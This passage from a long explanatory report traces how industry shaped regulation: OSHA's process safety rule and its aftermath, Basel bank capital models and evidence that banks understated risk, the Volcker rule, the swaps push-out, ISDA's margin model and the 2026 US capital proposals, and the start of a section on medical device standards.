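The rule on inspections is harder to attribute to either OSHA or industry. The proposal required inspection and testing to follow "applicable codes and standards". Firms complained that some codes were outdated, that others were contradictory, and that they might become liable for all of them. OSHA substituted "recognized and generally accepted good engineering practices", and explained that this could include a company's own internal standards. The American Iron and Steel Institute had suggested almost the same words, but OSHA's proposal had already used nearly the same phrase in a paragraph on equipment design. The wording was therefore OSHA's, but industry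 pressure led the agency to use it for inspections, which made the provision looser.

### What OSHA refused, and what industry tightened

RP 750 applied to flammable substances if more than five tons of gas or vapour could escape within minutes under "credible failure scenarios". OSHA kept the five tons but dropped the scenarios, so its rule covers any process with that much flammable liquid or gas (10,000 pounds). API accepted a limit based on inventory but asked OSHA to count only the part that would vaporize, since most of a crude oil spill stays liquid. OSHA declined because RP 750 focused on explosions, while workers also die in fires. A trace of this provision needs one line for the number, which came from industry, and another for OSHA's way of counting, which made the rule stricter than RP 750.

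OSHA also rejected API's requests to exempt certain natural gas facilities and to define exempt "unmanned" sites as those where an accident would affect ten people or fewer. It kept the proposed three years between compliance audits, though some firms wanted five and API's RP 750 allowed three to five.

Governments supplied much of the list of chemicals that determines which plants the rule covers. OSHA compiled it from lists by New Jersey, Delaware, EPA, the European Community, the United Kingdom and the World Bank, as well as by API, ORC and the National Fire Protection Association. It calculated thresholds for toxic chemicals much as Delaware did, then rounded most of them up. ORC lobbied throughout for its own formula, which would have raised the threshold for arsine, a highly toxic gas, from 100 pounds to 450 but lowered the one for acrylyl chloride from 250 to 200.

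Some industry comments pushed for a stricter rule. The proposal waived the permit for welding and other hot work when the supervisor who would have authorized it was present. ORC, Hoechst Celanese, Vulcan Chemicals and Mars objected, as did a department of the AFL-CIO, the union federation. OSHA then deleted the exception. ORC also asked OSHA to strengthen the contractor provisions considerably.

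After Pasadena, OSHA commissioned the John Gray Institute at Lamar University to study contract work in the petrochemical industry. The Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, had teams from two Texas universities review the study, and they advised against basing any national policy on it. OSHA set the study aside but still expanded the rule's contractor section, requiring plants to check a contractor's safety record before hiring it, review its performance periodically, and log injuries to its workers.

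### Did the rule ask for anything new?

A witness for the Oil, Chemical and Atomic Workers testified that the proposal amounted to telling industry, "Do what you have done." This is the most serious charge against a rule that grew out of industry documents, but evidence from the time contradicts much of it. Ozog and Stickles reported that companies often reviewed the safety of new projects but rarely carried out regular hazard reviews of existing plants, and that refresher training was rare at most facilities. BP estimated that one refinery at Marcus Hook, Pennsylvania, would need more than 50,000 working hours to set up an RP 750 programme and 22,700 more to maintain it. Ozog and Stickles put the effort at about half that for the refineries they had advised. They had an interest in describing the work as both necessary and manageable, but OSHA also found that no affected industry fully complied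 with the proposed rule.

The rule therefore required every company to follow the better firms' practice. That partly explains why API, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, BP and Amoco all supported it. OSHA estimated that if firms absorbed the whole cost, profits over the first five years would fall by an average of 1.2% at large establishments and 3.4% at small ones. A large company that already had a programme would face lower costs than competitors without one.

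### The 80% forecast

OSHA estimated that major accidents involving hazardous materials had killed an average of 330 workers and injured or sickened about 1,900 each year from 1983 to 1990. It forecast that the rule would cut both figures by 40% during the first five years and by 80% after that, when it would prevent 264 deaths a year.

The evidence for the 80% figure was thin. OSHA said it had used similar percentages for other rules. It cited data from Air Products and Chemicals that suggested a 97.5% reduction, and a consultant who had seen a median improvement of nearly 75% in the safety programmes of committed clients. The White House budget office pointed to a power plant project where accidents had fallen by only 56%. OSHA answered that the plant's hazards were smaller and its programme less complete, and that it was "not unreasonable to assume" another 25% from a binding rule. ORC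 endorsed the 80% figure, provided that firms complied.

No later count uses the same definitions. The closest comes from EPA, which runs a companion rule for many of the same plants. In proposing changes to that rule in 2016, EPA counted 1,517 accidents with reportable harm at covered facilities from 2004 to 2013, and 58 deaths, or about six a year. That is far below the 66 a year that OSHA expected to remain, but it doesn't confirm the forecast. EPA's rule covered about 12,500 facilities, half as many as OSHA's. OSHA's baseline of 330 deaths a year also looks too high. It implies 2,640 deaths over eight years, but the American accidents between 1983 and 1990 for which the preamble gives death tolls killed 45 people in total. Most of the baseline must have come from accidents that OSHA didn't describe, and some of those may have been of kinds the rule could not prevent.

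Dropping the notification requirement made the forecast harder to test. Without notifications, OSHA did not have its own list of the plants the rule covered, so it could not easily calculate their accident rate or decide which to inspect. It planned to get the plants' locations from EPA.

### Texas City

On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, overfilled a distillation tower. Liquid spilled from a vent stack, vaporized and ignited, killing 15 people and injuring about 180. All the dead were contractors in or near trailers that BP had parked close to the unit.

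The process safety rule covered BP's refinery. The Chemical Safety Board, an independent federal agency that investigates accidents but cannot issue rules, put much of the blame on BP's management and cost-cutting, and also criticized OSHA's enforcement. Its 2007 report found that between 1995 and 2005 OSHA carried out only nine of the comprehensive inspections designed for this rule in its targeted industries, none of them at a refinery. A performance rule depends heavily on inspectors because they have to judge whether a firm's own plan is good enough.

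Two of the Board's recommendations concerned the text of the rule. The rule requires firms to review changes to chemicals, technology, equipment, procedures and facilities, and the Board wanted OSHA to add organizational changes, such as mergers, staff reductions and budget cuts. The other recommendation concerned the trailers. In 1992 OSHA had added "facility siting" to the subjects that a hazard analysis must cover, because witnesses at the hearings had asked for it, but it did not specify how far people should be from a hazardous unit. API had published its own guidance on where to put buildings, and the Board found that it gave too little protection to people in trailers. At the Board's request, API issued a separate recommended practice on portable buildings in 2007, so an industry committee was still supplying this detail 15 years after the rule.

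### Reactive chemicals and storage tanks

Some chemicals are fairly safe alone but explode when heated or mixed with the wrong substance. OSHA took the reactive chemicals on its list from a National Fire Protection Association document and included only those with the two highest ratings, 3 and 4. The association devised those ratings for emergency responders. They describe a substance by itself, but many accidents start with a mixture.

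In a 2002 study, the Chemical Safety Board examined 167 serious reactive accidents in the United States between 1980 and 2001, 48 of which killed a total of 108 people. More than half involved chemicals that neither OSHA's nor EPA's process safety rule covered, and only about a tenth involved chemicals rated 3 or 4. The Board asked OSHA to extend its rule. The gap arose from borrowing a private rating made for another purpose, and did not require lobbying by the chemical industry. An agency in a hurry can do the same with any source.

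OSHA proposed to exempt flammable liquids stored in tanks below their boiling point without refrigeration. API asked it to use the existing definition of "atmospheric tank", and OSHA agreed, writing that the change merely clarified the exemption. In 1997, in a case involving the Meer Corporation, a judge at the tribunal that hears employers' appeals decided that the exemption applied even to tanks connected to a covered process. In 2001 a tank exploded at the Motiva refinery in Delaware City, Delaware, killing one worker, and the Chemical Safety Board asked OSHA to close the exemption for connected tanks. The judge's reading relied partly on wording that API had requested, but API had presented the change as a clarification, and nothing in the preamble suggests that either side foresaw the result.

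### The argument moves to guidance

After 1992, much of the dispute was about how to interpret the rule. In April 2013, a fire at a fertilizer dealer in West, Texas, set off ammonium nitrate, which is not on OSHA's list of covered chemicals, and killed 15 people. President Obama ordered a review of chemical safety rules, and in 2015 OSHA issued memoranda interpreting the existing text more strictly.

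In one memorandum, OSHA told inspectors how to apply "recognized and generally accepted good engineering practices". Trade associations, including API, challenged it in court, and in May 2016 OSHA replaced it with a version that gave firms more discretion, especially where an industry standard uses "should" rather than "shall". The phrase about good engineering practices had entered the inspection paragraph 24 years earlier because firms wanted freedom to choose their own standards, and they were now defending that freedom against OSHA's interpretation.

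The process safety rule exempts retail facilities. OSHA justified the exemption in 1992 on the grounds that shops keep chemicals in small packages, and gave petrol stations as an example. Later, without public notice and comment, it began treating any business that made more than half its income from sales to end users as retail, which exempted farm dealers with large tanks of ammonia. When OSHA withdrew that reading in 2015, dealers sued, and in September 2016 a federal appeals court ruled that the agency needed notice and comment to make the change.

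### The updates in 2026

The Chemical Safety Board made its recommendation on reactive chemicals 24 years ago. OSHA asked for information on a revision of the rule in December 2013 and consulted small businesses in 2016, but it has not published a proposal. In its September 2025 agenda, OSHA listed the revision among its long-term actions, a category for work on which it expects no new action within 12 months. Orr & Reno's *OSHA Regulatory Agenda 2026*, a law firm's summary, still lists it there.

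EPA's companion rule, the Risk Management Program, protects people outside the plant. Beveridge & Diamond's *RMP Rulemaking Redux*, another law firm's account, explains that the 1996 version based its Program 3 requirements, including the hazard analysis, on OSHA's rule. ORC's 1988 recommendations therefore also shaped a rule written by an agency that ORC had not been addressing.

The two rules have since diverged and partly converged again. EPA added requirements in January 2017 that followed from President Obama's review, repealed several of the main ones in December 2019, and expanded the rule again in March 2024. In February 2026 it proposed, in *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), to rescind or modify most of the 2024 changes to accident prevention, including the duty to analyse safer technologies and alternatives. One reason EPA gives is that data may not exist to show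 that those changes would reduce releases. It expects the proposal to save about $235 million to $242 million a year. According to Spencer Fane's *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026), the comment period had closed by August and the law firm expected a final rule later in the year.

EPA wants to bring its requirements closer to OSHA's again, so the 1992 text is now a reason to remove newer provisions. The standard of proof has also changed. OSHA adopted the rule based on an 80% forecast that rested partly on assumption, while EPA would drop requirements because nobody has data showing that they work. If EPA had applied that test in 1996, it might have struggled to justify the provisions it copied from OSHA.

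### The voluntary code

The chemical industry also tried regulating itself. After Bhopal, the Chemical Manufacturers Association in the United States adopted Responsible Care, a code that began in Canada, and made it a condition of membership in 1988. Members promised to follow management practices on pollution, process safety and community relations. For most of the period that researchers have studied, no outside auditor checked whether they did.

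*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members of the Responsible Care program with other chemical firms, using federal data on toxic releases from 1987 to 1996 and adjusting for plant size and type of business. Members did not reduce their emissions faster than non-members, and by some measures they improved more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit penalties, because a firm can benefit from the code's reputation without bearing the cost of following it.

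That comparison might reflect which firms joined rather than what the code did, because firms choose whether to join and those with the worst public image may have the most reason to. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to correct for this statistically, using factors that affect a firm's decision to join but, they assume, have no other effect on its pollution. In a sample of 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001, plants of member firms released 15.9% more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than comparable plants of non-members. Pollution across the whole sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the difference equals roughly four years of reductions.

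The same two economists got the opposite result for accidents. In *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), they studied 2,963 plants owned by 1,867 firms from 1988 to 2005, with a similar correction for self-selection. Membership reduced accidents by 2.99 per 100 plants a year, or 69%.

These results depend on the correction, since nobody can fully verify that the factors behind it affect pollution or accidents only through membership. If both results are right, the most likely explanation is incentives. An explosion destroys a firm's own equipment, stops production and brings in investigators, so the firm gains directly from preventing one, whereas most of the harm from routine emissions falls on other people. The process safety rule also applied to many member and non-member plants from 1992, and inspectors could penalize either for ignoring it, so the accident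 study does not show what the code would have achieved without the law.

### The offshore rule

OSHA had worked from ORC's recommendations, borrowed a few phrases from RP 750 and argued with API over the rest. After Deepwater Horizon, the offshore drilling regulator instead adopted all of API's Recommended Practice 75. Its 2009 proposal would have required only four elements of a safety management system, but the final rule required all thirteen in the API document. Adopting more industry text made the rule stricter than the government's own draft.

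API's document still left out some protections for workers. In 2013 the regulator added a second set of requirements, including a written plan for employee participation, authority for any worker to stop unsafe work, and audits led by accredited outsiders. OSHA's proposal had also left out employee participation until Congress required it in 1990. In both industries, the documents that companies and their consultants wrote covered equipment, procedures and training in detail, but workers gained a formal say in how the system ran only through a statute or a later rule.

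## Finance: bank rules before and after 2008

The process safety rule let each chemical plant choose its methods, but an inspector could still compare the plant's paperwork with its equipment. Bank supervisors gave up more control from the late 1990s, when they let large banks calculate for themselves the figure the banks then had to meet under the rules.

Most of these rules begin with the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central bankers and supervisors from the main economies. Central bank governors created it after the German bank Herstatt collapsed in 1974 and left banks abroad unpaid. The Committee's agreements have no legal force until governments write them into national law, so banks can lobby the Committee first and then their own governments.

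### What a bank must hold against a loan

Capital is the part of a bank's funding that belongs to its shareholders. The bank never has to repay it, so it absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. A bank that funds €100 of loans with €92 of deposits and €8 of capital can lose €8 before it owes more than it owns. Shareholders tend to prefer less capital, because they can earn the same profit on a smaller stake. Governments want more, because they often pay when a large bank fails.

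Under the Committee's 1988 agreement, known as Basel I, a bank multiplied each asset by a fixed risk weight, added up the results and held capital of at least 8% of the total. The weight for a company loan was 100%, so a €1 million loan needed €80,000 of capital, whether the borrower was an electricity utility or a struggling restaurant chain.

Basel II, which the Committee published in 2004, let large banks instead use a formula that converted their own estimate of a borrower's probability of default within a year into a risk weight. The table applies that formula to the same €1 million loan, with the standard assumptions that the bank would lose 45% of the loan in a default and that the loan has two and a half years to run. The table leaves out a 6% increase that Basel II applied to the total.

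| Rule | Estimated probability of default | Risk weight | Capital required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basel I | Not used | 100% | €80,000 |
| Basel II, bank's estimate | 1% | 92.3% | €73,900 |
| Basel II, bank's estimate | 0.5% | 69.6% | €55,700 |
| Basel II, bank's estimate | 0.25% | 49.5% | €39,600 |

Halving the estimated probability of default from 1% to 0.5% cuts the capital requirement by a quarter, and halving it again cuts the remaining requirement by 29%. At an estimate of 0.25%, the €80,000 that supported one loan under Basel I supports two loans of the same size.

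Nobody can observe a probability of default directly, and small ones are hard to check even afterwards. A bank that reports 0.25% for each of 1,000 borrowers should expect two or three defaults a year. If it has five, the true probability may be 0.5%, or the bank may have been unlucky. Even if 0.25% is correct, five or more defaults would occur about one year in nine, and more often in practice because defaults cluster in recessions. A supervisor who suspects an understatement may need many years of data to prove it.

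### How banks' models became the rule

The Committee first allowed banks to use their own models for market risk, which means losses on the bonds, shares and currencies that banks trade. In April 1993 it proposed fixed charges. Large banks already used "value at risk" models, which estimate, for example, the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only one day in a hundred. The Institute of International Finance (IIF), an association that international banks had founded in 1983 during the Latin American debt crisis, and other industry groups objected that fixed charges did not account for diversification and would make banks run a crude system alongside their own better models. In 1995 the Committee changed course, and its Market Risk Amendment of January 1996 let banks use their own models with a supervisor's approval.

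Tracing the amendment's text would attribute most of its numbers to supervisors. The Committee required a 99% confidence level, a ten-day horizon and at least a year of data, and told banks to multiply their models' results by three. Banks thought the multiplier excessive, but the Committee kept it and made it rise towards four when a bank's losses exceeded its model's figure more than four times in a year. Each bank still calculated the amount it had to hold with its own software, which readers of the rule could not see, so the bank's model had become the operative part of the rule for trading risk.

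Banks then asked for the same treatment of loans. In 1998 the IIF and the International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), the trade association of derivatives dealers and their clients, published proposals for recognising banks' credit models. The Committee refused to accept full models, reporting in 1999 that the data and the methods for validating the models were too weak. It settled on the "internal ratings-based approach", in which it wrote the formula and the banks supplied the inputs. Banks using the foundation version estimated only the probability of default, while those using the advanced version also estimated the loss in a default, the amount outstanding at default and the loan's maturity.

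The Committee changed the formula under pressure from banks and politicians. Banks complained that the drafts required them to hold capital against expected losses, which they already covered through interest charges and reserves, and in October 2003 the Committee agreed to drop this requirement. German politicians campaigned on behalf of smaller companies, and the Committee lowered the weights for loans to firms with a turnover below €50 million.

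Political scientists disagree about how much the industry controlled the result. Ranjit Lall argued in *From Failure to Failure* (2012) that large international banks, working through the IIF, reached the Committee early and obtained rules that favoured them over smaller competitors. Kevin Young found in *Transnational Regulatory Capture?* (2012) that lobbyists' access often did not give them influence. The Committee's refusal to allow full credit models supports Young. Lall's argument relies more on who benefited, and later research on German lending gives it some support.

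### Testing the banks' estimates

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) offers an unusually clean test of whether banks understated their risk estimates. It uses the German central bank's register of loans of €1.5 million or more. Of 1,603 German banks, 45 chose the model-based approach when Basel II took effect in 2007. These banks moved their loans to it one portfolio at a time, because the supervisor had to approve each model first, but they reported estimates for all their loans in the meantime. Two of them could therefore lend to the same company in the same year, and both estimate its chance of defaulting within a year, when only one had anything to gain from a low estimate.

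Banks reported a probability of default 22% to 29% lower when the estimate affected their capital requirement. The lower estimates reduced that requirement by 12.5% to 17.5%. Behn and colleagues also compared estimates with actual defaults across all model-based loans. They calculated that the banks would have needed €34.7 billion more capital, an increase of 76%, if they had used the actual default rates. That figure is rough, and the sample years, 2008 to 2012, include a deep recession, when even a fair long-run estimate would look too low. But the banks underestimated defaults in every year, and the comparison of two banks lending to the same company does not depend on the state of the economy.

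Banks charged higher interest rates on the model-based loans, which is harder to explain innocently because it suggests that their lending staff knew these loans were riskier than the reported figures implied. Supervisors did not see the rates on individual loans. Checking whether estimates dropped when a portfolio switched would not have revealed much either, because estimates for existing loans barely moved and the gap came from new lending. For model-based loans granted in the year after the reform, the estimates fell short of actual default rates by about 0.8 percentage points more in 2009, and 1 point more in 2010, than for loans granted in the year before.

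Behn and colleagues consider explanations other than banks deliberately shading their estimates. One is a winner's curse, in which the bank whose model is most optimistic about a company offers it the best terms and gets the loan, so optimistic estimates accumulate in the register without anyone intending it. They accept that this may happen, but think the interest rates are evidence that banks knew their estimates were optimistic. They say they have no evidence of fraud or regulatory capture, and that supervisors checking hundreds of models one at a time could have honestly missed the pattern.

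Large companies often borrow from a syndicate of lenders, and since 2009 US regulators have collected each big bank's own risk estimate for the same syndicated loan. Plosser and Santos (2014), economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, compared these estimates in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, which covers 15 banks and 14,870 loans between 2010 and 2013. Banks with less capital reported lower risk for the same loan. Average estimates could differ by as much as one percentage point between a bank with little capital and one with plenty, while the median estimate in the sample was 0.7%. A one-point difference was enough to change risk-weighted assets on a typical loan by 33%.

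A cautious bank might both hold more capital and rate its borrowers more harshly, so Plosser and Santos checked whether the same bank's estimates moved with its own capital over time, and found that they did. The bias was also larger for privately owned borrowers, where outsiders have less information to contradict the bank. However, some of the 15 banks were still in a trial period, in which their estimates did not yet determine their capital requirements, so they had a reason to prepare favourable models but no immediate gain from doing so.

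Trading models are easier to check, because a bank learns the next day whether its loss exceeded the model's figure. With an accurate 99% model, this should happen two or three times a year, or about 0.6 times a quarter. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng counted these breaches at large banks in *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk* (2017). They found that after a bank's equity fell, its losses exceeded its self-reported figure substantially more often in the following quarter. The effect was strongest at banks with large trading operations and during stress across the financial system, when supervisors most need accurate figures.

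In January 2012, after JPMorgan Chase's London traders had pushed the bank's investment office over its risk limit, the office switched to a new model that cut its reported value at risk from $132 million to $66 million. The bank had told its supervisor that the change would lower the figure, and the supervisor raised no objection. The traders went on to lose at least $6.2 billion, according to a Senate investigation.

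### The case for models

Fixed weights had also caused harm. If a safe company and a shaky one carry the same capital charge, a bank earns more on its capital by lending to the shaky one. Behn and colleagues note that critics made this point soon after Basel I. Banks also changed which assets they held to lower their capital requirements. A 2001 US rule gave top-rated slices of mortgage securities a weight of 20%, while an ordinary mortgage carried 50%. A bank could therefore cut its requirement by 60% by swapping its mortgages for top-rated securities backed by other mortgages. Many large banks held such securities when the market collapsed in 2007 and 2008.

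Internal credit models were not a major cause of American commercial banks' losses in the crisis, since those banks still calculated their capital requirements with fixed risk weights. The large investment banks, including Lehman Brothers and Bear Stearns, had used Basel II methods since joining a voluntary programme that the Securities and Exchange Commission created in 2004. Both systems failed in 2008, so the flaws of either one alone cannot explain the crisis.

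Supporters of models also argue that some variation between banks is legitimate. In 2013 the Basel Committee compared risk weights at large banks and attributed up to three-quarters of the variation to differences in what the banks held, and the rest to differences in banks' and supervisors' practices.

If supervisors wrote one model for every bank, all the banks would share its mistakes. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that the Federal Reserve's stress tests, which estimate each bank's losses in a hypothetical recession, expose the whole banking system to blind spots in the Fed's models. Behn and colleagues also doubt official models, because they expect banks that know how a model works to look for loans whose risk it underestimates.

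After the German reform, banks that adopted models increased their lending by about 9% relative to those that did not, which helped some borrowers. But only large banks could afford the systems, so the rule gave them an advantage over smaller ones. This fits the pattern Lall had described, whether or not the large banks had planned it.

### The Volcker rule

After the crisis, Congress barred banks from trading for their own profit and limited their stakes in hedge funds and private equity funds to a few percent. The provision, Section 619 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, is known as the Volcker Rule after the former Federal Reserve chairman Paul Volcker. Banks may still buy securities to sell to customers and hedge their risks. The same purchase of bonds could be a service to clients, a hedge or a bet, and Congress left five agencies to write the tests that tell these apart.

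Kimberly Krawiec, a law professor, studied the period before the October 2011 proposal using meeting logs that the agencies published under a transparency policy for Dodd-Frank. In her article *Don't "Screw Joe the Plummer"*, financial firms, their trade associations and their law firms account for about 93% of the agencies' meetings with outsiders on the rule. The public sent most of the roughly 8,000 early comment letters, but nearly all were copies of a form letter. A review in Jotwell quotes Krawiec describing the industry's letters as "lengthy" and saying they "contain cogent arguments" for a narrow reading of the ban.

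The size of the imbalance depends on whether one counts meetings or the organizations attending them. The Sunlight Foundation's *Regulators lobbied by industry testify on Volcker rule* reports at least 89 meetings, most of them with big banks. A single entry in the *External Meetings* log of the CFTC, the derivatives regulator, lists a trade association, a law firm and nine banks, which is one meeting but eleven organizations. By either count, public interest groups rarely attended.

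The final rule of December 2013 nonetheless moved in both directions.

| Provision | Proposal, 2011 | Final rule, 2013 | Main source of the request | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedging | Banks could hedge a whole portfolio | A hedge must reduce specific, identifiable risks, and the bank must analyse whether it does | Senators and reform groups, after JPMorgan's loss | Stricter |
| Chief executive's responsibility | No personal statement | Yearly statement that a compliance programme is in place | Reform advocates | Stricter |
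| Trading data for supervisors | Up to 17 measures | Seven measures | Industry | Looser |
| Foreign government bonds | Only US government debt exempt | Limited exemption for foreign debt too | Foreign governments and banks | Looser |
| Short-term secured lending and liquidity management | Outside the ban | Still outside the ban | Public interest groups asked for removal | Stricter option refused |

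The hedging change shows how a second accident can alter a rule that is not yet final. JPMorgan had described its London trades as a hedge of its overall portfolio, which the proposal would have allowed. After the loss, the agencies could hardly keep that wording. Public Citizen (2011), a consumer advocacy group, had asked for clearer limits and the removal of what it called "gratuitous exemptions" that the statute did not contain, but had much less success.

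Some definitions had large consequences that few outsiders would notice. Fund managers take a share of their funds' profits, called carried interest. When Congress discusses taxing it as pay, the industry defends it as an ownership stake. But according to The Nation's *The Volcker Rule*, the rule does not treat carried interest as ownership, so it does not count toward a bank's 3% limit on fund investments.

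The rule kept changing after publication. Two weeks after the agencies adopted it, the American Bankers Association sued over its treatment of certain securities that small banks held, and in January 2014 the agencies exempted most of those securities. In 2018 Congress exempted most banks with assets of $10 billion or less from the rule. The agencies rewrote the trading provisions in 2019 and added new fund exemptions in 2020. Since the 2019 revision, they have presumed that a bank's market-making is genuine if its traders stay within risk limits that the bank itself sets. A supervisor can rebut the presumption, but the bank now sets the starting point, as happened with capital rules in 1996.

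Banks had evidence for some of their claims. A 2018 study of corporate bonds by Bao, O'Hara and Zhou found that newly downgraded bonds became harder to trade after the Volcker rule, because dealers subject to the rule did less market-making. Such studies cannot settle whether easier trading is worth the added risk inside insured banks, which is a matter of judgement.

### The swaps push-out

Section 716 of Dodd-Frank denied federal support to banks that dealt in some of the riskier kinds of derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate, a share price or a company's solvency. In practice, this would have pushed that business out of the insured bank and into separately funded affiliates. Congress repealed most of the section in December 2014, and people have claimed ever since that Citigroup wrote the repeal.

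In May 2013, Eric Lipton and Ben Protess reported in the New York Times that more than 70 of the 85 lines in a House bill to cut back section 716 reflected Citigroup's recommendations. They had obtained the bank's emails. Two crucial paragraphs, which Citigroup had prepared with other banks, appeared in the bill almost word for word. The House passed the bill that October by 292 votes to 122, but the Senate did not act on it. In December 2014, negotiators put nearly the same language into a spending bill that Congress had to pass to keep the government open.

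The claim is therefore well supported, with two qualifications. The line count describes the 2013 bill and applies to the 2014 law only because the wording is so close. The word "reflected" also covers lines that followed the bank's advice as well as lines the bank wrote. Even a count of copied lines would give a cross-reference the same weight as an exemption. The two copied paragraphs are better evidence because they made the substantive change, which let insured banks keep every kind of swap except some tied to complex asset-backed securities.

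The repeal was defensible even though the industry wrote it. In 2010 the Federal Reserve chairman, Ben Bernanke, and the deposit insurer's chair, Sheila Bair, had both warned that section 716 would drive derivatives towards less supervised firms. Volcker thought it unnecessary alongside his own rule. Thomas Hoenig, the deposit insurer's vice chairman, opposed the repeal in 2014 because he thought it left a public subsidy behind risky trading. Supervisors had given banks until July 2015 to comply, so the main requirement was repealed before any bank had to meet it, and nobody can compare the results with and without it.

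### Margin: a model written by the dealers

The industry openly supplied the entire collateral calculation for derivatives that two firms trade directly with each other. In 2011 the G20 governments agreed that such firms should have to post initial margin, collateral to cover losses if one side defaults before the other can replace the trade. The Basel Committee and the international body of securities regulators set the standard in 2013. The margin must cover losses over ten days with 99% confidence, based on data that include a period of stress, and firms may not offset risks between, for example, shares and commodities.

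The standard let firms choose between a fixed schedule and an approved model. The schedule charges 4% of face value for an interest-rate swap with more than five years to run. The banks' complaint about crude weights is strongest when swaps offset each other. If two dealers have two such swaps with each other, each for €100 million, and the swaps exactly cancel out, the schedule starts from €8 million and allows a reduction of at most 60%. Each side still has to post €3.2 million against a position with no market risk.

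If the two sides of a trade used different models, they would argue over every collateral call, so ISDA built a single one, the Standard Initial Margin Model (SIMM). A firm calculates how much its trades would gain or lose from small moves in market variables such as interest rates and share prices, multiplies these sensitivities by ISDA's risk weights, and combines the results using ISDA's correlations. For the two cancelling swaps, the answer is zero. The largest dealers began using SIMM in September 2016, after American, Japanese and Canadian supervisors accepted it, and other countries followed. By contrast, after the Enron scandal, Congress moved the writing of audit standards from the accounting profession to a new public board.

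SIMM is less likely than a bank's credit model to understate risk. Every user applies the same published weights, so no firm can quietly adjust them to suit its own portfolio, and each trade has a counterparty that wants enough collateral. ISDA recalibrates the weights regularly, and firms check the results against actual price moves and report shortfalls. A 2024 EU law also makes the European Banking Authority responsible for validating the model centrally. But every dealer has to post margin as well as receive it, so dealers as a group still save money if the model sets margin too low, and a mistake in the model affects the whole market at once.

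### A floor under the models

The Committee moved towards limiting banks' use of their own models to calculate capital requirements. Its final Basel III package of December 2017 barred the advanced version of these models for loans to the largest companies, raised the minimum for estimated default probabilities, and introduced an output floor. Under the floor, a bank using models must also calculate its risk-weighted assets with the regulators' standard weights, and its total must be at least 72.5% of that result.

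For a bank whose only asset was the €1 million loan, with a standard weight of 100%, the floor would be €58,000, so an estimate of 0.25% would no longer reduce the requirement to €39,600. Below about 0.55%, a lower estimate would not reduce the requirement any further, whether or not it was honest. The bank would therefore save no capital by choosing a very safe borrower over a fairly safe one. Real banks apply the floor to their whole balance sheet, so cautious estimates in other portfolios can offset a low estimate in one.

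The European Union began phasing in its version of the floor in January 2025. American regulators had pushed for the floor in the Basel negotiations, and in 2023 they proposed rules that included it and would have raised capital requirements considerably. That proposal failed because of opposition from Congress, the banking industry and members of the Federal Reserve's board, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *US Banking Regulators Propose Reforms to Capital Requirements* (2026).

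The agencies replaced the earlier proposal on 19 March 2026. Under the new one, the largest banks would no longer use internal models for loans. They would use weights set by regulators, which would vary with factors such as the size of a mortgage relative to the value of the house. In her *Statements on Bank Capital Proposals* (2026), Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, called this the most significant departure from Basel and pointed out that it raises American requirements above those of foreign competitors. For loans, the United States would go further than the floor and end the discretion that Plosser and Santos had studied.

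For trading risk, the proposal would instead keep banks' models. The Federal Reserve's *Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework* (2026) describes a better measure for them to use, the average loss on the worst days instead of the threshold that separates those days from the rest. The proposal has no output floor to protect against a model that is too low. Michael Barr, the only governor to vote against it, explained in his *Statement on Bank Capital Proposals* (2026) that the standard calculation would serve as a cap. If a bank's model gives $60 million and the standard method gives $100 million, the bank uses $60 million. If the model gives $130 million, the cap protects the bank from the higher figure, and it uses $100 million.

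Barr counted more than 20 material deviations below the Basel standard. He calculated that the March proposals, together with planned changes to the stress tests, would cut the core capital requirements of the largest banks by 4.8%. Including an earlier relaxation of a separate borrowing limit, the cut for the most systemically important banks came to 6%, or $60 billion.

Bowman's figures sound different from Barr's partly because she groups the changes differently. In *Capital Rules for the Real Economy* (2026), a speech a week before the vote, she said the Basel part alone would slightly raise requirements for the largest banks, but a lower surcharge on those banks would slightly more than offset the increase. She defended the package by arguing that excessive requirements push lending to less regulated firms. The two governors also disagree on substance. Bowman expected the combined charge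 for trading and operational risk to stay largely unchanged once the stress tests were adjusted. Barr estimated that the trading changes, together with the new stress tests, would reduce the largest banks' overall requirements by 5.8%.

The March proposal set no date for banks to comply (Bautzer and Wilkes 2026, *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*). Comments closed in June, and on 1 December 2026 Bowman told Congress that she expected the Fed to vote on the final rule before the end of the month (Schroeder 2026, *Bowman*).

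## Medical devices: standards after the Dalkon Shield and later failures

Bank supervisors let large banks supply the figures that mattered, whereas American medical device law began by having the government write the technical standards. In 1976 Congress gave that job to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for what turned out to be about 1,100 types of device. It did not give the agency enough staff or a workable procedure, and private committees wrote most of the standards that device makers use today.

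### The law of 1976

The Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device placed in the womb, went on sale in the United States in late 1970, when manufacturers could sell most devices without FDA permission. By 1975 doctors and patients had reported at least 16 deaths, 25 miscarriages and numerous pelvic infections and perforations, according to *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011), a review by the Institute of Medicine, which advised the government. Pacemaker failures and eye infections from implanted lenses added to the pressure for regulation, and President Ford signed the Medical Device Amendments on 28 May 1976.

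In September 1970, before the Dalkon Shield scandal, a government committee under Theodore Cooper, director of the national heart and lung institute, proposed sorting devices into three classes by the amount of regulation each needed, as the Institute of Medicine's *Public Health Effectiveness of the FDA 510(k) Clearance Process* (2010) recounts. *Public Accountability and Medical Device Regulation* (Leflar, 1989) reports that the committee had pointed to 10,000 device injuries and 751 deaths over ten years. Like the Exxon Valdez spill, the Shield scandal advanced a proposal that already existed.

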